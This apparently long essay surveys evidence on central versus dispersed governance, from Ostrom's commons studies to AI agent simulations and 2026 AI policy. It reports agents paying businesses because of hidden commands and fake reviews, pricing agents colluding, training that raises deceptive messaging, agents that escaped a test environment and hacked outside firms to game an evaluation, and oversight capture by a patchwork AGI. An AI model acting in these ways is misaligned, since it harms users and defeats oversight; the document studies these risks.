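Experiments last an hour or two, but a farming village may run its canals for centuries. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues collected data on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal and compared those run by farmers with those run by the government. Wai Fung Lam had earlier judged Nepalese systems by their physical condition, how much water reached the farmers at the far end, and how much the farmers grew. After he allowed for differences in the environment, the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures. The farmers met regularly, made their own agreements, appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules.

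No one assigned the canals to farmers or officials at random, and officials may have taken over the places where farmers had failed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only a central body can look after a shared resource.

Ownership matters less for forests than how much their users monitor them. A comparison of 163 forests found no significant difference in density between the 76 that governments had declared protected and the 87 that they had not. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, forests tended to be denser where the users monitored them more. Decentralization can also fail. Where governments imposed it from the top without informing local officials and villagers, stable forests sometimes began to shrink.

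A study of policing in 80 American metropolitan areas found that those with many police departments were more efficient at direct services such as patrols, while those with few producers of radio communication and crime laboratory services were more efficient at those services. A patrol officer benefits from knowing the neighbourhood, but a laboratory needs expensive equipment that a small town would rarely use. The finding on patrols went against reformers of the time, who wanted to merge the many small departments into a few large ones.

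Elinor Ostrom spent years looking for the rules that successful communities have in common. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how much they may take, and none of them worked everywhere. She gave up and looked for more general features, which she called design principles. There are eight:

1. clear boundaries around the resource and its users;
2. rules that fit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits;
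3. a say in the rules for most people whom they affect;
4. monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
5. penalties that start low and grow with repeated offences;
6. quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
7. a government that recognizes the users' right to make their own rules;
8. several layers of organization where the resource belongs to a larger system.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, checked Ostrom's design principles against 91 studies. Ostrom, summarizing an earlier version of the review, reported that about two-thirds of the studies agreed with the principles. Some critics thought she left too little room for flexibility. The studies are not a random sample, since researchers tend to write about communities that are interesting or accessible. A community can also acquire good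 monitors because it was already doing well.

The last two principles qualify the case for local control. A village can manage its forest only while the government keeps loggers out and lets the village's own rules stand. So communities that survived for centuries rarely did so alone, and the principles describe local authority within a larger system that protects it.

### An elected punisher

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, tested how people respond to a small central authority, a monitor who can punish everyone else. In groups, 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda chose how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot that benefited everyone. In some groups, one person could punish those who gave little. Some of these monitors were chosen by lottery, and others were elected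 by the farmers.

*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) found that central punishment raised farmers' contributions in a game, and that the farmers responded more to an elected monitor than to one with the same powers chosen by lottery. Farmers who deferred to the monitor in the game also tended to cooperate more in their actual cooperatives, which suggests that the game's results are relevant outside it. An election may also select people whom the others already respect, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of winning a vote from the effect of being the sort of person who wins.

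Other laboratories have disagreed about whether one punisher does better than many. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer their power to punish to other players. Groups in which everyone kept the power failed to stop free-riding. In groups that could transfer it, cooperative players who did not want to punish gave their power to those willing to punish for the common good, and cooperation lasted under a central authority that the players had created themselves.

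Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, varied how accurately players knew what the others had contributed. When the information was moderately unreliable, players who could all punish one another did so more and more, and often punished people who had cooperated. This kept cooperation going for longer, but the punishment used up much of the gain. A single punisher rarely punished cooperators, but did not get people to contribute more. A town that wants to avoid injustice may therefore prefer a court to mutual punishment, even if the court does not increase contributions.

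How punishers are chosen and paid helps to explain the differences. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, found that punishment by peers works better than punishment by a central authority, but worse if the group elected the authority. *Punishment*, a review article, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders helped only if they received a flat fee and did not profit from the fines. For AI, this is a reason to be wary of a regulator funded by the penalties it collects, or a company that sells the tool for detecting offences and is paid per offence.

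### Officials and their monitors

The imposed rules in these experiments had honest enforcers, but real governments cannot assume theirs will be honest. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) studied 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who buy ordinary supplies such as paper for public offices. Another office must approve each purchase before payment. It exists to prevent waste and corruption, but its staff can ask for more documents and delay payment for months.

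The researchers and the provincial government randomly assigned officials to one of four groups. One group received more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of documents that the approving office could demand. A second could win bonuses for good value, a third received both, and a fourth continued as before. Autonomy alone lowered the prices officials paid by about 9% without lowering the quality of the goods. Prices fell most where the approving office was slow, which suggests that delay had been raising them. Bonuses had little effect on average and helped only where the approving office did not delay purchases.

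The central check cost more than it saved in many places, but the officials were still supervised. According to *Autonomy*, a VoxDev article about the experiment, greater freedom may have to come with rigorous audits after the purchase. The article also mentions the danger that freer jobs may attract dishonest people, which a two-year trial could hardly detect. Savings are easiest to measure for goods like paper, where the main thing an official can get wrong is the price. Nobody could compare prices this way for a vaccine programme or the design of an AI system that awards benefits.

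Huang, Li, Ma and Xu (2017), in *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights*, tested Hayek's argument about distance more directly by examining which of China's state-owned firms had been handed from higher to lower levels of government. The further a firm was from the government that oversaw it, the more likely that government was to hand it down. The link was stronger where communication was difficult and where firms differed more in performance, so that officials could learn less about one firm from knowing another. We would expect this pattern if knowledge were hard to send to the capital.

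The pattern was much weaker in industries the central government considered strategic, where Beijing tended to keep control of firms even when distance made them hard to supervise. The study shows which firms officials chose to give up, but not whether those firms did better afterwards, and the choices served the state's aims rather than the workers' freedom. The results do suggest that a government may accept knowing less about firms in order to keep control of them. If AI makes distant firms easy to supervise, officials will no longer have that reason to give them up.

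### Fourteen people and the lowest number

Most of these games spread the damage, since one cheat takes only a little from everybody. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published a test of the weakest-link case in 1990. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and in dollars each player earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anybody chose) − 0.10 × (her own number).

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and nobody can do better by changing. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while one other person chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Everybody therefore wants everybody to choose 7, and the only reason to choose a lower number is fear that somebody else will.

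Pairs who played together repeatedly mostly reached 7, while groups of 14 to 16 fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Much of this difference comes from the odds that everyone else will choose 7. If each person is 95% likely to choose 7, those odds are 95% for a player with one partner but only 51% for a player with thirteen others. Roberto Weber later showed that a group can keep a high standard if it starts with two people and slowly adds newcomers who have seen what the others have done.

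These results matter for weakest-link harms because the players had goodwill and a shared aim, and these were not enough. The players lacked a way to be sure of what the others would do. An inspector can provide that certainty without setting anyone's aims, and so can a common rule that everyone sees the others obey.

### A machine that drafts common ground

Discussion helped groups of eight so much that many researchers have wondered how to extend its benefits to millions of people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that fair discussion gives decisions their authority.

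Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a question such as the minimum wage or universal childcare. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then wrote criticisms, the system revised its drafts, and the group judged the results. Arrow's theorem applies to every voting rule, and rankings like Ann's, Ben's and Carla's would produce a tie. The system partly gets around this by writing new options that may suit people who disagreed about the old ones.

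More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their opinions were often closer together after the exchange. The successful statements followed the majority while including the minority's criticisms. An online assembly chosen to resemble the British population gave similar results.

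A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The members spoke only to the machine, so the trial left out the scolding and promising that seems to have helped Ostrom's groups. No one had to act on a statement either, and five people may agree that childcare should be "affordable and of high quality" but still disagree about who should pay for it.

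Taiwan came closer to a real decision in March 2024, when its digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertisements that used faked images of celebrities. A few hundred of them, chosen to reflect the population, deliberated online in small groups facilitated by an AI system. The legislature passed a law against such fraud that summer. The government had already wanted to act, so the discussion probably did more to shape the law's content than to get it passed.

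In early 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran a larger consultation about its future. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast over a million votes on them, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarized the result. Large majorities agreed on more than half of the ideas. This fits the suggestion that people who disagree about politics in general may share many specific aims. But the participants were volunteers, and they could approve ideas without weighing them against each other, such as a new clinic against a new road.

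Two other findings from 2025 show what could go wrong with AI mediation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed about 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by an AI system and expected it to be worse. People who already liked AI minded less, so AI-run consultations may attract unrepresentative participants. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI mediator does not have to persuade anyone, but whoever runs it chooses how it drafts. A slight bias in every group's statement would be much harder to notice than a biased speaker at a public meeting.

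### Why both results can hold

The evidence favours local decision-making where the useful facts are available locally and the consequences are mostly local, as in setting prices among collectors, managing water in a Nepalese village, patrolling a suburb and buying paper for an office in Punjab. It favours a common authority where too few people want to cooperate, where nobody volunteers to do the punishing, where equipment is costly, or where one failure harms everyone.

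These findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. The elected monitor in Uganda could punish farmers who gave too little but could not tell them what to plant. Nepalese farmers chose their own crops and still appointed someone to watch the sluices. The "central" authority in Uganda was also a neighbour from the same cooperative, so the studies in favour of an accepted authority are weak evidence for rule from a distant capital. They are much better evidence against the second premise of the liberal objection, that a common aim needs a body to set it, because several groups set an aim by talking and could appoint their own enforcer when they needed one.

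A society full of AI differs from these groups in more than size. Nobody can watch thousands of agents making deals every second the way the farmers could see who had opened a sluice at night. Cheap sensors and AI systems might let villages monitor more than they do now, but they would give the central government the same information. Officials who monitor others can also use that power to stay in office, whereas a laboratory monitor's power ends with the session.

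The most serious gap is that none of these studies tested what happens when nobody needs the participants' contributions. The pot in Uganda contained the farmers' money, the Nepalese canals depended on the farmers' labour, and a monitor who drove everyone to stop contributing would have had nothing left to protect. If AI did the work, the pot would fill without the farmers' contributions. Researchers could test this by having a machine pay into the pot, giving the monitor a share that doesn't depend on the farmers, and seeing whether elected monitors still treat the people who chose them fairly.

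## Simulations with AI agents

Unlike laboratory experiments, computer simulations need no human participants. Researchers have simulated markets, fisheries and election campaigns with AI agents and observed how the agents behave with nobody in charge. One orderly simulated market is enough to refute the claim that order always needs somebody in charge. Simulations are weaker evidence about real societies, because everything in them comes from the designers' assumptions or the models' training.

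### A planner that could hardly lose

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares a central planner with two kinds of market in the same simulated economies, each with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner and the firms follow fixed formulas and use no language models. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3%, calculates what every industry must produce to supply the others, and holds reserves of essential goods. In the markets, prices rise when goods run short and firms adjust their output over ten rounds. A scoring formula adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution.

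The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 and 0.27 for the two markets. In a simulated fuel crisis, the average shortage of essential goods was 8% under the planner, and 78% and 67% in the markets. The planner did better than both markets in every economy, and a program that searched for damaging shocks found none that reversed this result.

Much of this comes from how the program sets up the firms. It assigns each of the 140 firms at random to one of 150 industries, so the chance that a given industry gets none is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39%. In the economy examined, 61 industries had no firm, and no firm could move into them however high the price rose. The planner sets a target for every industry and uses the network of supplies between industries, which the firms ignore. The program also fixes the planner's score for violating people's rights at zero.

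The paper acknowledges these advantages, and also that its test leaves out discovery. The list of products never changes, and innovation appears only as a penalty in the score. A better test would let planners and firms search for new products and learn from failed investments. Despite the paper's title, the regions also make no decisions of their own. The planner receives an average of what they know, so the simulation gives it much of the knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect. The test does show that arithmetic is not the main obstacle to planning, since the program solved the production equations for 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second.

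### Agents that buy and sell

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models do the trading. Some agents act for customers, and others for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

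Each customer wants certain items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and an order missing any one of these is worth nothing to her. The designers set the value of a complete order at twice its average price. If a meal costs $11 on average, a customer who gets everything for $10 gains $12, while one who pays $10 to a restaurant without the outdoor seating she wants loses $10.

When the search tool always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain without anyone assigning customers to restaurants. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a customer who picks the cheapest suitable menu without asking about extras. By talking to each other, the agents thus shared information that prices don't include, such as whether a restaurant has parking.

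When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food. Invented awards, fake reviews and hidden commands in business descriptions also led some models to pay those businesses, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them.

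These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own design caused part of the trouble with long lists. The market also had no memory, so cheating one customer did not hurt a restaurant's business with the next. Although nobody directed the trading, one central platform kept the catalogue, ran the search and handled the payments. The gap between the two search tools shows how much power the operator of such a platform has over who trades with whom.

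### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two shops buy an item for £6 and a hundred customers a day will pay up to £10 for it. If both shops charge £10, each sells 50 and earns £200. A shop that cuts its price to £9 sells 100 and earns £300, but only until its rival responds. After a price war both might charge little more than £6 and earn almost nothing. Two shops that foresee this may keep charging £10 without speaking to each other.

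Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level in simulated markets with few sellers. They did this without any instruction to collude, partly to avoid price wars. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially changed the prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this matters more than earlier results with simpler learning programs, because those programs often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested agents that sell several goods and choose how much of each to sell, and found that they divided the market among themselves.

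Collusion is easier when there are few sellers, and would be harder if newcomers could enter the market easily. Still, the result weakens the argument that prices can replace a central director. In Hayek's example, tin users economize because a high price signals scarcity. If the price is high because two selling programs avoid undercutting each other to prevent a price war, users economize even though tin is plentiful. Competition law offers limited help because it mainly forbids agreements, and these agents never make one.

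### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title comes from Scott Alexander's essay, tested whether competition for an audience makes AI less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different biographies and chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages and, in a second version, also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

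The trained models usually won more often and misbehaved more often. After training with comments, Llama won 56% of sales contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. This is a 14% relative increase, but only about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts became more accurate. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%.

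El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by age, sex, income and similar details. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased again, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This suggests that training also made the model more persuasive to people, but it does not show how often people would believe false claims.

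The simulated audience saw only the messages and could not look up the facts, return a product or warn other buyers. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the ways a defender of markets would expect lying to be punished. El and Zou partly recognize this when they suggest testing real users who can penalize fabrications. The experiment supports a modest form of Alexander's argument, that rewards for winning can make AI agents less honest even when they are instructed to be truthful.

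When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, a safeguard rejected their election material, but they found no comparable limit for sales or social media. A company can impose such a rule on its customers, but not on people who train open models themselves.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. Five agents running on the same model decide how much to take in each of twelve rounds. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the lake's rules. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish, and the stock left after each catch doubles up to that limit. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 units remain. If each agent takes 10 units per round, 50 remain and the lake refills each time. If each takes 12, the stock grows back to only 80 after the first round and 40 after the second,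 and the third catch empties the lake.

All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. The agents had to communicate to succeed, as did Elinor Ostrom's students. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one remedy the designers tried. They thought the agents may have been failing because they could not predict the long-term effects of their choices, so they added a line to the instructions stating how much everyone could take before the stock shrank.

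A shared resource may also run out simply because there was too little for everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents that overuse a shared energy supply, checks for this by calculating whether an ideal planner could have kept the supply going. If so, the agents failed to coordinate. The planner is only a standard of comparison, and nobody in the simulation has its knowledge or power.

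Agents may be worse than people at policing one another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an earlier simulation in which models designed for careful reasoning avoided paying to punish free riders and contributed less themselves, which left everyone worse off. People in laboratory experiments often pay to punish even when they lose more than they gain. The paper also notes that earlier simulations gave every agent equal rights. Its own design lets one agent seize everything left in the pool, which makes it the closest of these simulations to society A.

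### Overseers and dispersed checks

Many teams of AI agents now have a manager agent that reviews the others' work and can send it back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) isolates this power by comparing teams with the same models, tools and instructions. It calls the earlier evidence on hierarchy contradictory and reports that the largest study of failures in agent teams traced most of them to unclear tasks and agents working at cross-purposes, rather than to too little supervision. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varies how many decisions a central agent leaves to the others, and found that this made only a modest difference and that the type of task mattered more.

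These teams resemble a company because someone outside sets their goal. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) more closely addresses how a society should govern itself. In its simulation, thirty agents can hand decisions to centres they choose. Larger centres are more efficient, but any centre can exploit its members, who can respond by leaving.

A simplified example shows how a centre's size affects how much it can overcharge its members. Suppose a centre costs £60 a month to run, its members share the cost equally, and an agent that manages alone pays £10 a month. With fewer than six members, the centre is not worth joining. With ten, each member's share is £6, so the centre can overcharge each of them by up to £4 before they would rather leave. With thirty, each share is £2, so it can overcharge by up to £8. But if a rival centre offers the same service for £4, the centre with thirty members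 can overcharge by only £2.

In the simulations, systems with several centres of authority formed repeatedly, sometimes from below and sometimes when a concentrated authority broke up. None was stable, because agents moved towards larger centres to share costs and left when they were exploited. This is the best simulated evidence here that dispersed authority can arise without a director. The result depends on agents being free to leave, which the residents of society A are not, and on centres being unable to stop them.

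### General intelligence made of many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) connects these simulated societies to the safety of advanced AI. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In most safety research, AGI is expected to arrive as one powerful model that a developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and include Krier, suggest that it may first emerge from many less capable agents working together. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

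To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. Together they can do what none could do alone. Specialized agents may also be cheaper than one very capable model, and common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. General ability could therefore appear gradually, without any developer deciding to build it or noticing it.

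Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

1. rules for the market in which agents trade, with limited connections to the outside world;
2. minimum safety standards for each agent;
3. monitoring by software and independent human overseers;
4. outside regulation, including legal liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power.

The market rules are the most detailed. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee, because the text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. An agent would deposit a bond before accepting a risky task, and would lose it if an independent AI judge found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerously unstable.

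Most of these are general rules, and the table compares some of them with the simulations.

| Proposed rule | Related result | What the simulations left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for harming a shared resource | Agents often exhaust a shared pool | Whether a fee would stop them |
| Detection of collusion | Pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement | How to tell collusion from ordinary pricing |
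| Verified identities and reputations | Fake awards and reviews win payments from some models | Buyers who remember who cheated them |
| Safety certificates that earn a higher price | Training to win an audience often increases false claims | Whether buyers would pay more for a certified agent |
| Limits on concentrated power | Agents leave centres that exploit them | Centres that members cannot leave |

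The simulations give good reasons to want such rules but little evidence that they would work. The experiment in which human traders harmed one another and a tax removed most of the loss supports fees better than anything in the table. Another problem with certificates is that safety checks may make an agent slower and more expensive than its rivals. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that nobody has yet modelled this formally for markets in safety.

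The proposal also needs what Tomašev and colleagues call "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure". Somebody must keep the register of identities and operate the circuit breakers. The researchers warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture these controls and use them as weapons. They therefore want several independent overseers, but do not explain in detail how to keep the overseers honest.

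Tomašev and colleagues would hide the conditions that trigger an intervention, since agents could otherwise stay just below the limits. A tax office also keeps its methods for choosing whom to audit secret, but the tax law is public and taxpayers can appeal. If a market's overseers could stop a firm's agents for crossing an unpublished limit, the market would be governed more by command than by general rules. Public rules, secret inspections and a court that can examine both afterwards would keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

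### What real people know and control

None of these simulations tests whether a society uses the knowledge that real people hold. Software generated the customers in the Magentic market, their tastes and the value of their meals. The agents had to find out which restaurant had outdoor seating, but the designers had already written down the answer. A real customer may discover that she dislikes the music only after she sits down. Language models have learned a lot from written text, but much dispersed knowledge is unspoken. Their training data probably also includes accounts of shared pastures and the experiments on them, so an agent that spares the lake may be repeating what it learned in training rather than working out a solution.

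The simulations also don't measure whether people keep their influence. Their scores count fish, profits and satisfied orders, but not whether a customer could change how the platform ranks restaurants. A market of obedient agents could reach the highest possible score even if the people it serves had no way to change its rules. That market would be a failure under a control-based definition of misalignment.

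Researchers could give AI agents to real shopkeepers and customers, let the participants trade with their own money, and ask them to change a market rule halfway through. Such an experiment would show whether people can still notice a problem, agree on a change and make the agents follow it. It would take much longer to learn whether they could still do so after ten years of leaving shopping, bookkeeping and negotiating to their agents.

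## Where control over AI is held now

Many shop managers stopped making their own decisions long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that gave each store instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the chain's co-founder, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central buyers came to choose each store's stock.

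Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model predicts that AI will move control towards headquarters, offer these cases as early evidence, together with figures on the American economy:

- The four largest retailers had less than 15% of retail sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% today.
- Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.
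- Across the private sector, the combined share of an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

National market concentration can rise without customers losing any choice. Suppose four towns each have two independent shops, all the same size, so the four largest owners have half of all sales. If two chains then each buy one shop in every town, they have all the sales, though every customer still chooses between two shops. But two headquarters now make the decisions that eight owners used to make, so fewer people try out different ideas, and a resident with a complaint has to persuade a distant office.

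Most of these figures also predate language models, and cheaper freight or lenient merger policy may explain part of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. In one of their few examples with a language model, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, and the shop lost money. They also report that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow much more in sales than in staff. Such a company controls more of the economy while depending on fewer workers for its size, which is the loss of implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

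### Who owns the computers and the models

Private companies own most of the machines that train advanced AI. Pilz and colleagues reported in April 2025 that companies' share of the computing power across 500 AI supercomputers had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. About 75% of the power was in the United States and 15% in China. These supercomputers made up only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so the shares are rough. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies also produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before.

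These companies depend on a few chipmakers, above all Nvidia, and on the government that licenses chip exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the administration for months before it agreed to allow these sales. When Huang resigned over a scandal in November, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it did so 11 days after he left. Neither Huang's lobbying nor the pressure on the board required a law, and no court reviewed either.

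*Open-weight* models work against this concentration. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and no supplier can switch it off. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Either lag is short enough for a town that only wants help with its accounts. But developers can stop publishing new models, and the largest open models need expensive computers.

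The policy dispute over open models is partly about that lag. The programmer Simon Willison describes a July 2026 open letter defending open development, which Anthropic did not sign. The company replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. Distillation helps followers catch up cheaply, so a successful crackdown would probably lengthen the lag even if open models stayed legal.

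Among users, the evidence points to dependence on a few suppliers who can still lose their customers. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, or roughly a tenth of the world's adults. In late 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that American companies spent 40% of their money for access to language models on Anthropic's, 27% on OpenAI's and 21% on Google's. Economists measure such concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. Ignoring the small suppliers, this gives

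0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28,

and 1/0.28 is about 3.6, so the market was as concentrated as one with three or four equal suppliers. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures. By its own estimates, though, OpenAI had held 50% in 2023, so customers had moved a great deal of business in two years.

Switching suppliers gives less independence if the models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match a third of the time. So ten governments using ten different models may have fewer than ten independent judgements.

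### The request for a brake

Most of the steering measures of 2026 came after an accident. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

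In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs say that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which he considers the most important open letter in years.

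The letter doesn't specify who would operate the tools. Governments probably would, since the effort is international, and they would have to see which companies were training what. A liberal can object that the tools would stay available to every later government. But without them, a government facing an emergency would improvise, probably with blunter orders. The signers' employers might also gain from a slowdown that preserved their lead. But if the limit applied only to the most advanced training runs, followers could keep catching up, while a limit on everyone would keep companies in their current positions.

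In June, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a policy essay on five subjects, including the balance of power between state and society. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wanted binding audits of the most advanced models. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

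These steps would give power to different groups. Evaluators inside a company could see a lot but could not stop anything unless the company, a contract or a law let them. If the company can also dismiss them, their main protection is the right to publish. Coordination would give the leading companies joint power over how fast everyone's AI improves. Global cooperation would give power to governments, including some that their own people cannot remove.

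Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked for something close to the second step. They sponsored the laws on advanced AI in New York, Illinois and California, and on 3 September they called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They added that the framework should not replace government action, which they expect to be slower than the technology.

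Critics who favour free markets can object that rivals who agree to hold back their products form a cartel. Competition law usually forbids such agreements whatever the motive, and state legislators cannot grant an exemption from federal law. Outside verification partly answers this objection because it makes secret favours harder, but inspectors could verify a quota as easily as a safety test. The terms of the agreement matter more. Newcomers remain free to compete under a rule that no one releases a model before it passes a published test, but not under a schedule that sets how capable each company's next model may be.

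### An accord without a law

At the end of September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced on 3 December, after officials had met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic:

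- By 31 December 2026 each company forms an internal team, hires an outside auditor to monitor model safety and announces how it will introduce controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it has minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

Under this accord the companies keep nearly all the power. They write the standards and hire the auditor, and their own directors judge the result. An auditor may start work a month before the standards exist. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a stake in the answer, but finance has long had the same problem with auditors who depend on their clients.

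A liberal might prefer the accord to regulation because it forces nobody to do anything, but voluntary agreements between a government and a handful of firms have their own dangers. A company that breaks the accord cannot be sure what the president will do, and one that follows it has no ruling to appeal. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that when formal rules become too slow to make, agency officials turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see or challenge. A company's promises to the White House are also a poor substitute for the general law and the courts that he prefers.

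### Fifty rulebooks or one

California's AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois has enacted its own law. Under these laws, developers choose their own precautions, but states can punish them for secrecy or broken promises. Courts can overrule the attorney general, and voters can replace the legislators. Toner, who criticized licensing, considers such transparency rules compatible with an open society.

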